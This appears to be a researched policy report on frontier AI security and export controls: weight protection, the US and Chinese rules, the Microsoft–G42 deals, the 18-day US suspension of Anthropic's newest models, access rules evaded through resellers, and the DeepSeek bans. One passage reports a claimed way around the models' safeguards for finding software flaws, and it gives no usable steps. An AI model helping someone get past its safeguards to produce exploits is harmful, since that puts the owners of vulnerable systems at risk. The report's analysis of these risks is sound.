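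Amodei said no actual or suspected security incident had prompted the decision to delay training, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to security, alignment, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. It had set up highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and planned to do more research in similar environments to protect its unpublished methods. The delay could last longer if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

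A six-week delay is substantial in this industry. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and are usually six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so six weeks is about 12 to 23% of the lead over China. But a Chinese company that obtained the weights of Anthropic's best model could erase that lead at once, so the delay may be worthwhile even if it only modestly reduces the chance of theft. Investors didn't seem alarmed, since Anthropic's shares rose by nearly 16% on the day of the announcement, though other news may have contributed.

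Anthropic also said that it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei called this typical of what companies were finding with AI, in a passage quoted in Birchtree's *AI thinks different*. The post adds that some other companies have found many more. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were or how many remain, because a single flaw that exposes the weights matters more than thousands that expose nothing valuable. Still, an attacker with a similar AI model might have found many of these issues first.

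Anthropic is replacing some outside software with its own, which Claude is helping to write. This would reduce the risk of tampered updates like those that affected LiteLLM's users. But new code introduces new mistakes, and Anthropic will have to find and fix flaws that thousands of outside programmers might have noticed in a popular open-source package.

The strictest measures also slow everyday research. Rosen says better protection would require companies to isolate their systems, control their supply chains more tightly and restrict employees' access to sensitive information, all of which could delay new models. An engineer who once tried a new software package in five minutes might have to wait for a review, and a researcher might no longer be able to see a colleague's results.

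Smaller companies have fewer people available for security work. In May 2025, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or closely related jobs. At a Ukrainian or Taiwanese company with 40 employees, the same share would be two people, who could not operate an isolated cluster and monitor its traffic day and night. They could still require physical security keys, give only a few people access to the weights, and store the encryption keys in another country.

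## What do governments require before AI is sent abroad?

A company that has secured its models may still need a government export licence to put them, or the chips that run them, in another country. The licence usually comes with conditions, such as limits on who may enter the building or which customers may use the machines. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the licences for AI technology.

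### Chips, weights and access

Chips are the easiest part of an AI system for governments to control. They pass through customs, inspectors can count them years later, and a government that dislikes how a buyer uses them can block the next shipment.

A government can forbid the transfer of model weights abroad and punish whoever makes it. But a company can send them electronically in minutes, and inspectors cannot determine afterwards how many copies exist.

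When a foreign customer uses a model through an API, only questions and answers cross the border. BIS long treated such use as outside its powers, telling companies in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export, as long as they received no source code or underlying technology. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Congress has been considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought BIS lacked it.

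An export can also happen inside the United States. If an American company shows controlled technology to a foreign employee in California, the law treats this as an export to the employee's country. AI laboratories employ many foreign researchers, so export rules can limit which of them may do their jobs.

### The American rule on weights

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the first American rule to control model weights. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations) and exempted open-weight models. Ten thousand chips, each doing a million billion useful operations a second, would take about four months to reach that number.

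The rule sorted countries into tiers. Companies from the United States and a list of close allies could keep their weights in most other countries without a licence if the building met set security standards, but not in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. An American developer could therefore have run such a model at its own secure site in Abu Dhabi, but would have needed a licence to give the weights to an Emirati company.

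To close gaps, BIS also applied the controls to weights that a foreign company produced abroad with American chips, and to versions that somebody had compressed or trained further. It warned cloud companies to ask any foreign customer renting computing power to train a controlled model whether the customer planned to take the weights out of the country.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that critics had called the rule rigid and too broad, and that some allies complained that nobody had explained why they were in a lower tier. Older controls on chips stayed in force, but the United States no longer had a general rule on where a company could keep its weights.

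### What Microsoft and G42 agreed

A series of separate deals took the rule's place, as in the UAE. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The companies also signed an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement". Microsoft (2024) called it binding and said the companies had developed it in close consultation with both governments. Despite the name, the agreement is a contract between two companies, in which each promises to give security assurances to its own government.

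The companies have not released the text of the agreement, but Microsoft has described parts of it. G42 must find out who its customers are and stop Chinese firms from using Microsoft's technology to train AI models. Both companies must meet or exceed American standards for cybersecurity, physical security, data protection and export controls. Chavez adds that a joint committee is meant to meet every quarter to check compliance.

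If G42 breaks the agreement, Microsoft can impose financial penalties and enforce them through arbitration in London. Microsoft told Reuters that this would let it seize G42's assets in many countries without going through Emirati courts, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad*. Michael McCaul, then the Republican chairman of the House foreign affairs committee, said he still feared Chinese espionage and complained that Congress had received no comprehensive briefing.

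Microsoft still needed a licence to bring advanced chips into the UAE. The Commerce Department approved one in September 2024 for a site that Microsoft operates. Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal* reported the terms, citing unnamed sources. Microsoft had to keep out personnel from countries under an American arms embargo, including anyone working for an organisation headquartered in China, and anyone on American blacklists. Nobody could use the chips to train models for people from the embargoed countries.

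Microsoft runs its own cloud service in a separate part of G42's data centres. Chavez concludes that the agreement and the licence appear to cover only this part. If G42 trains a model elsewhere on another supplier's equipment, or even runs some Microsoft technology itself, the terms probably don't apply.

### The approvals of November 2025

In November 2025, Microsoft said it had already brought the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s, an older AI chip often used as a unit of measurement, into the UAE. It had received more licences that September, allowing the equivalent of 60,400 more chips, which would nearly quadruple the total. Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025) reports that Microsoft had nearly run out of computing capacity in the country.

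G42 had to wait longer for chips of its own. On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for G42 and the same number for Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and that BIS would monitor them. The department did not specify the requirements in its announcement.

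The approvals were much smaller than the Gulf companies had hoped. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year and Humain had advertised 600,000 over three years. It also notes that before the approvals, the UAE's national security adviser, who chairs G42, invested half a billion dollars in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy. The timing is a reason to want security checks that outsiders can see, though it doesn't prove that the investment affected the decision.

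Humain's safeguards were even less visible than G42's. A month before the approvals, Chavez found no published security agreement for either of its two big American partnerships, with Amazon and Nvidia. The Nvidia deal worried Chavez more because Humain would own and operate the machines, whereas under the Amazon deal an American company would at least run the cloud software.

### G42's Regulated Technology Environment

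G42 (2025) said it would run the newly approved chips inside its "Regulated Technology Environment", a set of security rules and controls for American technology. According to the company, the framework follows BIS guidelines and has American approval. It includes restricted access to buildings and systems, background checks on staff, constant monitoring and logging, and separation from G42's other work. The controls draw on a catalogue of security measures from NIST, the American standards institute.

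G42 later announced plans to verify each chip's location and track its use cryptographically, to show that only authorised customers are running work on it. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said the approach could be "unprecedented", according to Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*. If it works, American officials would no longer have to rely on occasional visits to find out whether chips have been moved.

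However, G42 described much of this as something it intended to do, and the company would be reporting on itself unless American officials could test the data independently. Location checks also provide little evidence that model weights are secure, because somebody could copy a model without moving the chip in Abu Dhabi that runs it.

### What changed in July 2026

The American rule that moved the UAE into the same export category as close allies took effect on 10 July 2026. Only approved organisations qualify to buy AI chips freely there, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), though some press reports gave the impression that anyone could.

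*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) allows UAE government agencies, G42 and G42's cloud company, Core42, to receive advanced chips without a licence. The exemption also covers Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries. Anthropic is not listed, but it runs Claude on servers belonging to three companies that are. Everyone else in the UAE, including other state-owned companies and government contractors, still needs a licence or BIS approval. BIS aims to decide on new applicants within 30 days.

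The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS announces otherwise. The two companies are supposed to become American by then, or they will have to apply again. According to Just Security, Emirati officials have promised that American investors will own most of G42. This would give the US government more legal power over the company, although its data centres would still be in the UAE.

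BIS expects the rule to save exporters about 50 licence applications a year, worth $950 in paperwork. The loss of the conditions attached to the licences matters more. Just Security argues that G42 can now buy chips and host frontier models without the security terms Commerce imposed on earlier shipments, and that the limits on remote use by Chinese customers have also lapsed.

The new rule requires every "end user" of the chips to be approved, so a Chinese company could not have them delivered to its own office in Dubai. But if it rented time on G42's machines over the internet, it might not count as an end user under BIS's traditional view of remote access. American rules against supplying foreign military intelligence still apply, though a company that wants to hide its purpose can rent through a middleman, as Claude's resellers have shown.

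### Who checks the terms?

The public can read the July rule in full, but it knows most of the other arrangements only from summaries and leaks:

| Arrangement | What is public | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–G42 agreement, 2024 | Descriptions by Microsoft | A joint committee of the two companies |
| Licence for Microsoft's site, 2024 | Some terms, through unnamed sources | Microsoft, and BIS as the licensing authority |
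| Approvals for G42 and Humain, 2025 | Number of chips, and that conditions exist | BIS |
| Regulated Technology Environment | G42's own description | G42, under American and Emirati guidance |
| UAE export rule, July 2026 | Full text and approved companies | BIS, which has export-control staff in the UAE |

Microsoft has a conflict of interest as a supervisor because it owns part of G42 and wants the partnership to grow. It also has a strong reason to be careful, since after a leak to China it could lose future licences and the trust of the developers whose models it hosts. Microsoft says it uses industry auditing standards to check compliance, but outsiders cannot read the results.

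As far as their public terms show, none of these documents forbids a company from keeping frontier weights in the UAE. In 2024 Smith told Reuters that the partnership might later export weights, though he gave no date. One idea was a "vault within a vault", a physically separate part of the data centre with its own entry restrictions. By November 2025 Microsoft said it was using its chips in the UAE to provide models from OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, so some of those companies' weights were probably already in the country. Microsoft did not say which models, and it may have sent some requests to servers elsewhere.

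The developer and its cloud company therefore mostly decide whether model weights should be kept there. But the Commerce Department showed a month before the July rule that it could step in without warning.

### Eighteen days without Fable

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter signed by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered customers abroad and foreigners living in the United States. Fortune (2026) reports that it also covered Anthropic employees who were not American citizens.

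The government had restricted only foreigners, but Anthropic could not separate them from American users at such short notice, so it switched off both models, including Fable, for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models, according to a Reuters report relayed by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*. Mayer Brown says an American company had reportedly warned officials about a way around the models' safeguards. The fear was that hackers could use this workaround to find zero-days and write programs to exploit them.

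Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the concern. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it said it had reviewed a demonstration of the technique, which essentially involved asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The model had found a few minor, known flaws, which Anthropic said other public models could find without any such technique. It argued that no developer can yet make safeguards impossible to bypass, so applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a clear and fair legal process based on technical facts.

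Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the flaw, and the government did not publish the evidence others would need to judge. Even if Anthropic was right about the demonstration, officials may have worried about what a more skilled attacker could do with the same method. That concern would justify an urgent investigation more easily than a ban on every foreigner, including engineers in allied countries.

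The legal basis was also new. Lutnick relied on a power to control emerging technologies and on a rule against helping foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual support, but finds no precedent for using these powers against every foreign person. Commerce had never before treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing partly that the government had exceeded its authority.

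On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. The exemption covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026) notes that the letter did not mention Fable. OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners after talks with the government, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he supported extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

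Lutnick withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. In return, the company had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. These promises are too general to show whether the government was right about the safeguards. The dispute lasted only 18 days, which probably left the legal question unresolved for any future model that concerns officials.

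For a company working in a contested region, the order added a risk that good local security could not remove. The service could suddenly become unavailable even if the servers were safe, the customer was honest, and the host government was a close partner of the United States.

### China's draft controls

China proposed its own export restrictions on 16 October 2026, when its commerce and science ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI. The list would extend a catalogue that bans companies from exporting "prohibited" technologies and requires them to get permission to export "restricted" ones.

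China's draft export rules would prohibit exports of AI agents designed for national defence or critical infrastructure, and of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. Exporting the weights, source code, design or training methods of other advanced models would require a licence.

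ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model would need a licence if it met any one of three tests for being advanced enough. It would qualify if its developer trained it with at least 10^26 operations, it has at least two trillion parameters, or it ranks among the world's ten best on some measure, such as performance, safety or amount of use.

The first threshold, for computing power, matches the one in the withdrawn American rule, but it would have covered no Chinese model released by 20 October, because the largest had used roughly a fifth of that amount. The parameter test would cover more. Chinese developers are short of chips, so they often build very large models that use only a small share of their parameters for each task, which reduces the number of operations. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models above two trillion parameters, including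 Moonshot's Kimi K3. The ranking test is the vaguest because the draft doesn't say whose rankings count, and different testers often disagree.

Under China's draft export curbs, putting a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export. A Chinese company could get an automatic licence if it owned the foreign servers, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Installing the model on an Emirati customer's machines, or on Amazon's cloud, would presumably require a full review. Both Beijing and Washington have thus found it easier to approve a foreign site when one of their own companies runs it. Unlike the June order against Anthropic, the Chinese draft does not restrict foreigners who use a model through an app or API.

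Technology that is already public would be exempt, so anyone who has downloaded Kimi K3 could keep using it. ChinaTalk suggests this gives developers a reason to publish their next large models before the final rules arrive. The ministry has also promised automatic licences for open-source development. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes the ministry's explanation that hostile groups could use AI to write malicious code and attack infrastructure or defence systems. ChinaTalk thinks the draft is also meant to protect valuable Chinese inventions from foreign competitors.

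Some duties began at once. Until the final list takes effect, Chinese companies must register exports of all 40 technologies in advance, including exports they have started but not finished. They must also register if a foreign owner takes control of the technology. These rules follow the case of Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after an investment review. Under the new system, the company would need permission even if it moved its headquarters abroad.

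### Do conditions make exports safe?

Supporters of the Gulf deals can point to changes at G42, which removed its Huawei equipment, accepted checks on its customers and agreed to let Microsoft run part of its data centres. G42 would have had much less reason to make these changes without the prospect of American chips. Smith told Semafor that Microsoft's work on cybersecurity and physical security would help other American cloud companies expand in the UAE.

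The conditions are strongest where an American company operates the machines. Microsoft can refuse a customer, cancel a password and keep its own logs without relying on G42's honesty. It has less control over the building that houses the machines. If the Emirati authorities copied a model there, a London tribunal or an American export ban could not undo the theft.

American officials also know little about what happens after a shipment. Chavez found no central body in Washington that monitors how American AI systems are used abroad, so the government mostly has to react after something goes wrong. Large projects are harder to monitor. A data centre might start with 100,000 approved chips and grow through additions that each look harmless. Ten successive additions of 5% would bring it to about 163,000 chips, possibly without anyone reviewing the whole site.

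Chavez still prefers managing these risks to leaving the market to China, and argues that Huawei, Alibaba and Baidu will not wait for Washington to decide. Smith gave the Trump administration a similar warning in 2025. Microsoft profits from looser controls, but the concern is reasonable, especially for countries that want a data centre soon and have no strong loyalty to either side. IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out* reports that investors also warned during the June shutdown that the United States was giving Chinese open-weight developers time to catch up.

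These complaints concern both strict conditions and sudden orders. Strict conditions add cost, but a company that knows about them in advance can plan for them, as Microsoft did when it built a site to meet the terms of its licence. A sudden order is much harder to plan for, even if it lasts only a few weeks. The American government could therefore keep requiring guards, logs and customer checks without losing many buyers, provided it published the terms and applied them consistently. Instead, it has relaxed the conditions for G42 while showing foreign customers how quickly it can cut off a model.

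China may not gain as many of those customers as the critics expect. A Gulf company that wants to run an unpublished Chinese model on its own servers could soon need Beijing's permission, and the tests for granting it are still unclear. Some Gulf investors already seem to want a third choice. Just Security notes that MGX, an Abu Dhabi AI investment company, has increased its investment in a data centre near Paris whose main customer is the French developer Mistral.

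## How do these risks change where companies sell, host and hire?

Governments set some limits on where an AI company can operate, but the company makes many of the decisions itself, such as which customers to accept, where to put servers and which offices to close. Executives often give security as the reason when law, politics or commerce matters just as much. The distinction matters because giving fewer people access can reduce a security weakness, but it won't satisfy a sanctions law or win back a lost customer.

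### Where OpenAI and Anthropic sell

OpenAI publishes a list of places where it supports its API and treats everywhere else as unsupported. In June 2026 the list included Taiwan, Israel, Palestine, Lebanon, Sudan, Yemen, the UAE and Ukraine "with certain exceptions". It left out China, Hong Kong, Russia, Belarus, Iran, Syria and North Korea.

War doesn't disqualify a country from OpenAI's list of supported countries. OpenAI gives no reasons on the list, but the omissions follow US rivalries and sanctions much more closely than physical danger. The excluded parts of Ukraine are presumably the territories that Russia occupies and the United States sanctions. Selling remote access in a war zone is also fairly safe for OpenAI, because the model weights stay elsewhere.

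OpenAI may block or suspend anyone who uses its services from an unsupported country or offers them to others there. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, customers from supported countries may also have trouble logging in while they travel. OpenAI's country list contains no rules about who owns the customer.

Anthropic restricts access by ownership as well as location. In September 2025 it barred companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions, wherever they operate. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore lost access, although Singapore is a supported country. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* called it the first such policy change by a major American AI company.

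Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives several reasons for the rule. The legal reason is that China can compel companies under its control to share data or help its intelligence services. The security reason is that subsidiaries could distil Claude. Anthropic also has a political aim, that AI serve American and allied strategic interests, and a partly commercial concern, that Chinese companies could use Claude to compete with "trusted technology companies".

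The legal reason is less convincing for a customer than for a supplier. A Chinese-owned bank that uses Claude sends its own data to Anthropic and receives none of Anthropic's confidential data. The Chinese government could make the bank hand over Claude's answers or let somebody else use its account. Those risks are real, but they are more like distillation than like a Chinese supplier reading its customers' files.

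The 50% threshold is also harder to apply than it looks. Suppose a company in Shanghai owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a software firm in Dubai. The Shanghai company controls both, but its share of the Dubai firm is only 36% (60% of 60%). Anthropic says it intends to exclude companies whose ownership subjects them to control from an unsupported region, so the Dubai firm probably can't use Claude. A simple majority test would also miss minority investors, who can have a lot of influence.

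An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times in 2025 that the rule would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, a considerable amount for a company with revenue of nearly $4.6 billion that year.

In November 2026 Russian media reported a new ban on employees of Russian companies using Claude. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) said Anthropic had tightened its rules and would block Russian-controlled organisations from 12 November, including on cloud platforms. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) found no difference between the old and new versions of Anthropic's page on supported regions. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) also describes most of that month's changes as clarifications.

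Anthropic's rules already excluded people physically in Russia, companies registered there and those companies' employees abroad, as Meduza explains. Enforcement changed when Anthropic strengthened its checks in August and September, and Russian account holders faced mass bans in October, according to Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude*.

### What do the rules achieve if people can resell access?

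Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its rules provided 5 to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts total revenue for that period at $33 billion, so those customers paid roughly $1.7–2.3 billion.

Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of this came from unsupported regions, because the company's filing doesn't identify the customers. Sostav says the violations include unauthorised resale and use in countries such as Russia, but some of the customers could be Americans who broke other rules. The estimate could rise as Anthropic finds more violations. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that the company expects the share to shrink after its stricter checks.

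Large companies, as well as individuals, have reportedly found ways around the rules. In July 2026, *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) described reports that Ant Group and ByteDance had used overseas entities and cloud services to reach Claude. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* names Microsoft's Azure as one of those services. These are allegations, but they show where an ownership rule is likely to fail, since a valid API key doesn't identify who owns the company using it.

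Selling through cloud companies complicates checks on who owns a customer. Anthropic sold 47% of its services by value through Amazon and Google in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). The two companies collect customers' payments for Anthropic and keep about 16 cents of every dollar. Anthropic therefore relies partly on them to identify a customer's owners, and they lose revenue whenever they turn a customer away.

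The rules still stop a Chinese bank from openly signing a large contract, getting technical support or promising its own customers that a Claude-based product will keep working. They also let Anthropic cut off a violator without proving distillation. But a determined developer can buy access from a reseller, so the rules are better at stopping companies from building openly on Claude than at keeping its answers out of China.

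### Why American companies moved AI teams out of China

American companies have also reduced their AI engineering staff in China. In May 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft had asked 700 to 800 people there, many of them cloud computing and AI engineers, to consider moving to countries such as the United States, Ireland or Australia. Microsoft called the offers a normal part of managing a global business and said it remained committed to China. The US government was tightening its technology controls at the time, so politics probably played a part.

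IBM closed its Chinese research and development operations three months later, affecting more than 1,000 employees. Its business in the country had been shrinking, and managers told staff that the company would move the work elsewhere. The decision looks mainly commercial. Amazon closed an AI research laboratory in Shanghai in July 2025. One of its scientists blamed "strategic adjustments" caused by tensions between the United States and China, while Amazon described the closure as part of wider job cuts, and both explanations may be true.

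The same month, Microsoft said it would stop using engineers in China to help maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems, a change more clearly made for security reasons. The news organisation ProPublica had revealed the practice days earlier. American "digital escorts" with security clearances entered the engineers' commands for them, but some lacked the expertise to recognise a harmful one. Microsoft's change removed a specific kind of access, whereas closing a whole laboratory may remove hundreds of people who had no sensitive access.

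Moving an engineer from Beijing to Vancouver puts the engineer and their laptop beyond the reach of Chinese police, but it does less to prevent pressure on parents who stay behind. If the company closes the office instead, people who know its methods may go to work for Chinese competitors. They can't lawfully take files with them, but they will still have the knowledge they gained on the job.

Microsoft has taken a more selective approach at its research laboratory in Beijing. In January 2024 the New York Times reported that the company had restricted the laboratory's work on sensitive subjects, including quantum computing and facial recognition, and would not hire from universities linked to the Chinese military. Microsoft kept access to some of the country's best researchers while limiting what they could reveal. This works only if managers know in advance which research is sensitive. That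 is difficult in AI because a method for making one model cheaper may turn out to improve many others.

### China's limits on travel, and the move of Manus

In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that travellers might disclose confidential information, or that Washington might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. Canada had arrested Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at America's request in 2018. Those who still went had to report their plans beforehand and describe the trip afterwards.

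The Information reported in March 2025 that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely and had handed over their passports. Such limits reduce the chance that a foreign government will recruit or arrest a researcher. They also make it harder for the company to sell abroad, attend conferences or hire people who want to be free to leave the country.

Manus, which makes an AI agent for tasks such as research and programming, tried to get around these problems by moving from China to Singapore. It launched in China in March 2025, having built the agent partly on Claude, which Anthropic doesn't sell there. The American investment firm Benchmark led a funding round of about $75 million. By July, Manus had moved its headquarters to Singapore, transferred about 40 core staff and laid off most of the others in China. Commerce and politics explain the move better than any known cyberattack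 does, since Manus wanted American models, money and customers.

When Meta agreed that December to buy Manus for more than $2 billion, it said Manus would have no remaining Chinese owners and would stop operating in China. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that authorities had barred two of the founders from leaving China during the investment review that later undid the deal. Manus had moved its legal address and many of its staff, but its founders were still Chinese citizens who had developed the original technology in China. A buyer of such a start-up needs to know where it is registered, where its code was written and whether its founders can travel.

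### The cost of judging people by nationality

Restrictions based on country can easily become restrictions based on nationality. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that some users said Anthropic closed their accounts after they verified their identity with a Chinese passport, while others kept their access. Anthropic's published criteria are where people are and who controls their company. A passport is poor evidence of either, since a Chinese student in Toronto may have no connection with any excluded company. However, these reports come from users, and Anthropic may have had other reasons for some of the bans.

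Employees can face a similar problem, as Anthropic's foreign staff did under the June 2026 order. A company may have to follow such an order, but it can also lose staff through its own choices. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese physicist who had worked on Claude, left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025. He wrote that Anthropic's statements about China accounted for about 40% of his decision, although he thought most of his colleagues would disagree with those statements.

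The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, was meant to catch economic spies but led to several failed prosecutions of scientists. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities and published the results in 2023. Of those surveyed, 72% said they didn't feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. The respondents were not a random sample, so the true proportions may be lower. Still, American AI companies would be hurt by losing such people. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States.

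Many security specialists would rather base access on a person's role and on careful vetting than on nationality. In a hypothetical laboratory of 1,000 researchers, 380 are from China, and three would steal model weights if they could, two of them from China. Excluding everyone from China would stop those two thieves, but it would also shut out 378 honest people and leave the third thief with access. If the laboratory instead gave access only to the 50 people who need it, chosen without regard to nationality, the expected number of thieves among them would be 0.15 (three times 50, divided by 1,000).

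The calculation assumes that thieves don't deliberately seek those 50 jobs. Some would, so the laboratory also has to vet the people who hold them. Vetting can miss people who come under pressure later, and a rival state can more easily threaten employees whose parents live there. But a company can ask everyone in a sensitive post about foreign relatives, property and job offers, and give them someone to call if a government contacts them. An employee who expects to lose their job for reporting a threat will probably keep quiet.

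American export rules can require a company to get a licence before a foreign employee sees controlled technology, but American employment law restricts discrimination by citizenship. General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 in 2023 after the Justice Department said its export checks had discriminated against some non-citizens. A company should therefore identify which technology needs a licence before it asks which employees may see it.

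### What four governments did about DeepSeek

Chinese companies face suspicion abroad because foreign users send them data. DeepSeek's app became popular worldwide in January 2025, and within weeks regulators and security officials began to restrict it.

| Place | Main finding or stated reason | What the measure covered | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | DeepSeek gave inadequate answers about its use of personal data | Processing of Italian users' data | Since 30 January 2025, with no end date |
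| South Korea | DeepSeek sent data abroad without users' consent | New downloads of the app | From 15 February to 28 April 2025 |
| Taiwan | Data could leak to China and endanger national security | Government bodies, state schools, state-owned companies and critical infrastructure | Since early February 2025, with no end date |
| Australia | Unacceptable security risk to the government | Federal government systems and devices | Since 4 February 2025, with no end date |

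Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what data it collected, where it stored the data and whether it used them for training. The company replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority disagreed, ordered it to stop processing Italians' data and opened an investigation. DeepSeek's response probably made things worse, since it could hardly negotiate with a regulator whose authority it denied. Italy's competition authority later resolved a separate complaint about false answers by accepting DeepSeek's promise of clearer warnings.

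The most specific finding came from South Korea's privacy regulator, which said DeepSeek had transferred personal data to companies in China and the United States without consent. It said DeepSeek had also sent the text of users' prompts to Volcano Engine, a cloud company owned by ByteDance. DeepSeek said it used Volcano Engine to improve security and the service, and stopped sending it prompts on 10 April. The regulator told DeepSeek to delete the prompts it had already sent. By then, DeepSeek had appointed a local representative and admitted that it hadn't paid enough attention to Korean law. The app returned to the stores, though several ministries had also blocked DeepSeek on their own computers.

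Taiwan and Australia were mainly protecting government information. Taiwan's digital ministry cited data crossing the border, a concern because Beijing claims the island. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the government had considered the risk to its systems, not the company's country of origin. Neither ban stopped private citizens from using the app, and Australian agencies could seek exemptions for limited purposes such as security research.

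None of the four governments published evidence that Chinese intelligence had read users' conversations. Italy and South Korea didn't need any, because DeepSeek could break privacy law even if no intelligence agency had seen the data. A company can fix privacy problems, as South Korea's decision to restore downloads shows. Taiwan's concern is much harder to resolve, because DeepSeek would still be subject to Chinese law even if it complied with privacy rules.

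Most of these concerns were about DeepSeek's service, not its published weights. Microsoft's Brad Smith told the US Senate in May 2025 that the company's employees weren't allowed to use DeepSeek's app, partly because it stores data in China. But Microsoft offered DeepSeek's R1 model to its cloud customers. When Microsoft runs the model in its own data centres, DeepSeek doesn't receive the prompts.

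### A hypothetical hospital

*The following case is hypothetical.* A hospital network has six sites in a country that depends on two undersea cables and has a hostile neighbour. The hospital network wants a frontier model to summarise patients' records, translate discharge letters and help doctors with difficult diagnoses. It can use the model remotely, ask the developer to run it in a local data centre, or install an open-weight model on its own machines.

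| | Remote access | Local inference by the developer | Open-weight model on hospital machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure of weights | None in the region | High: the developer's secret weights are in the country | No secret to steal, unless the hospital has trained the model on patients' records |
| Exposure of patient data | Records go abroad, to the developer and possibly its government | Records stay in the country, but the developer and data-centre operator may have access | Records stay in the hospital, which has to protect them itself |
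| Delay | About 0.1 seconds extra per request | Almost none | Almost none, if the hospital has enough chips |
| If both cables fail | Stops | Continues until the servers need permission from abroad | Continues |
| If a government withdraws the licence | Stops | Stops, or the developer breaks the law | The installed copy continues; new versions and spare chips may not arrive |

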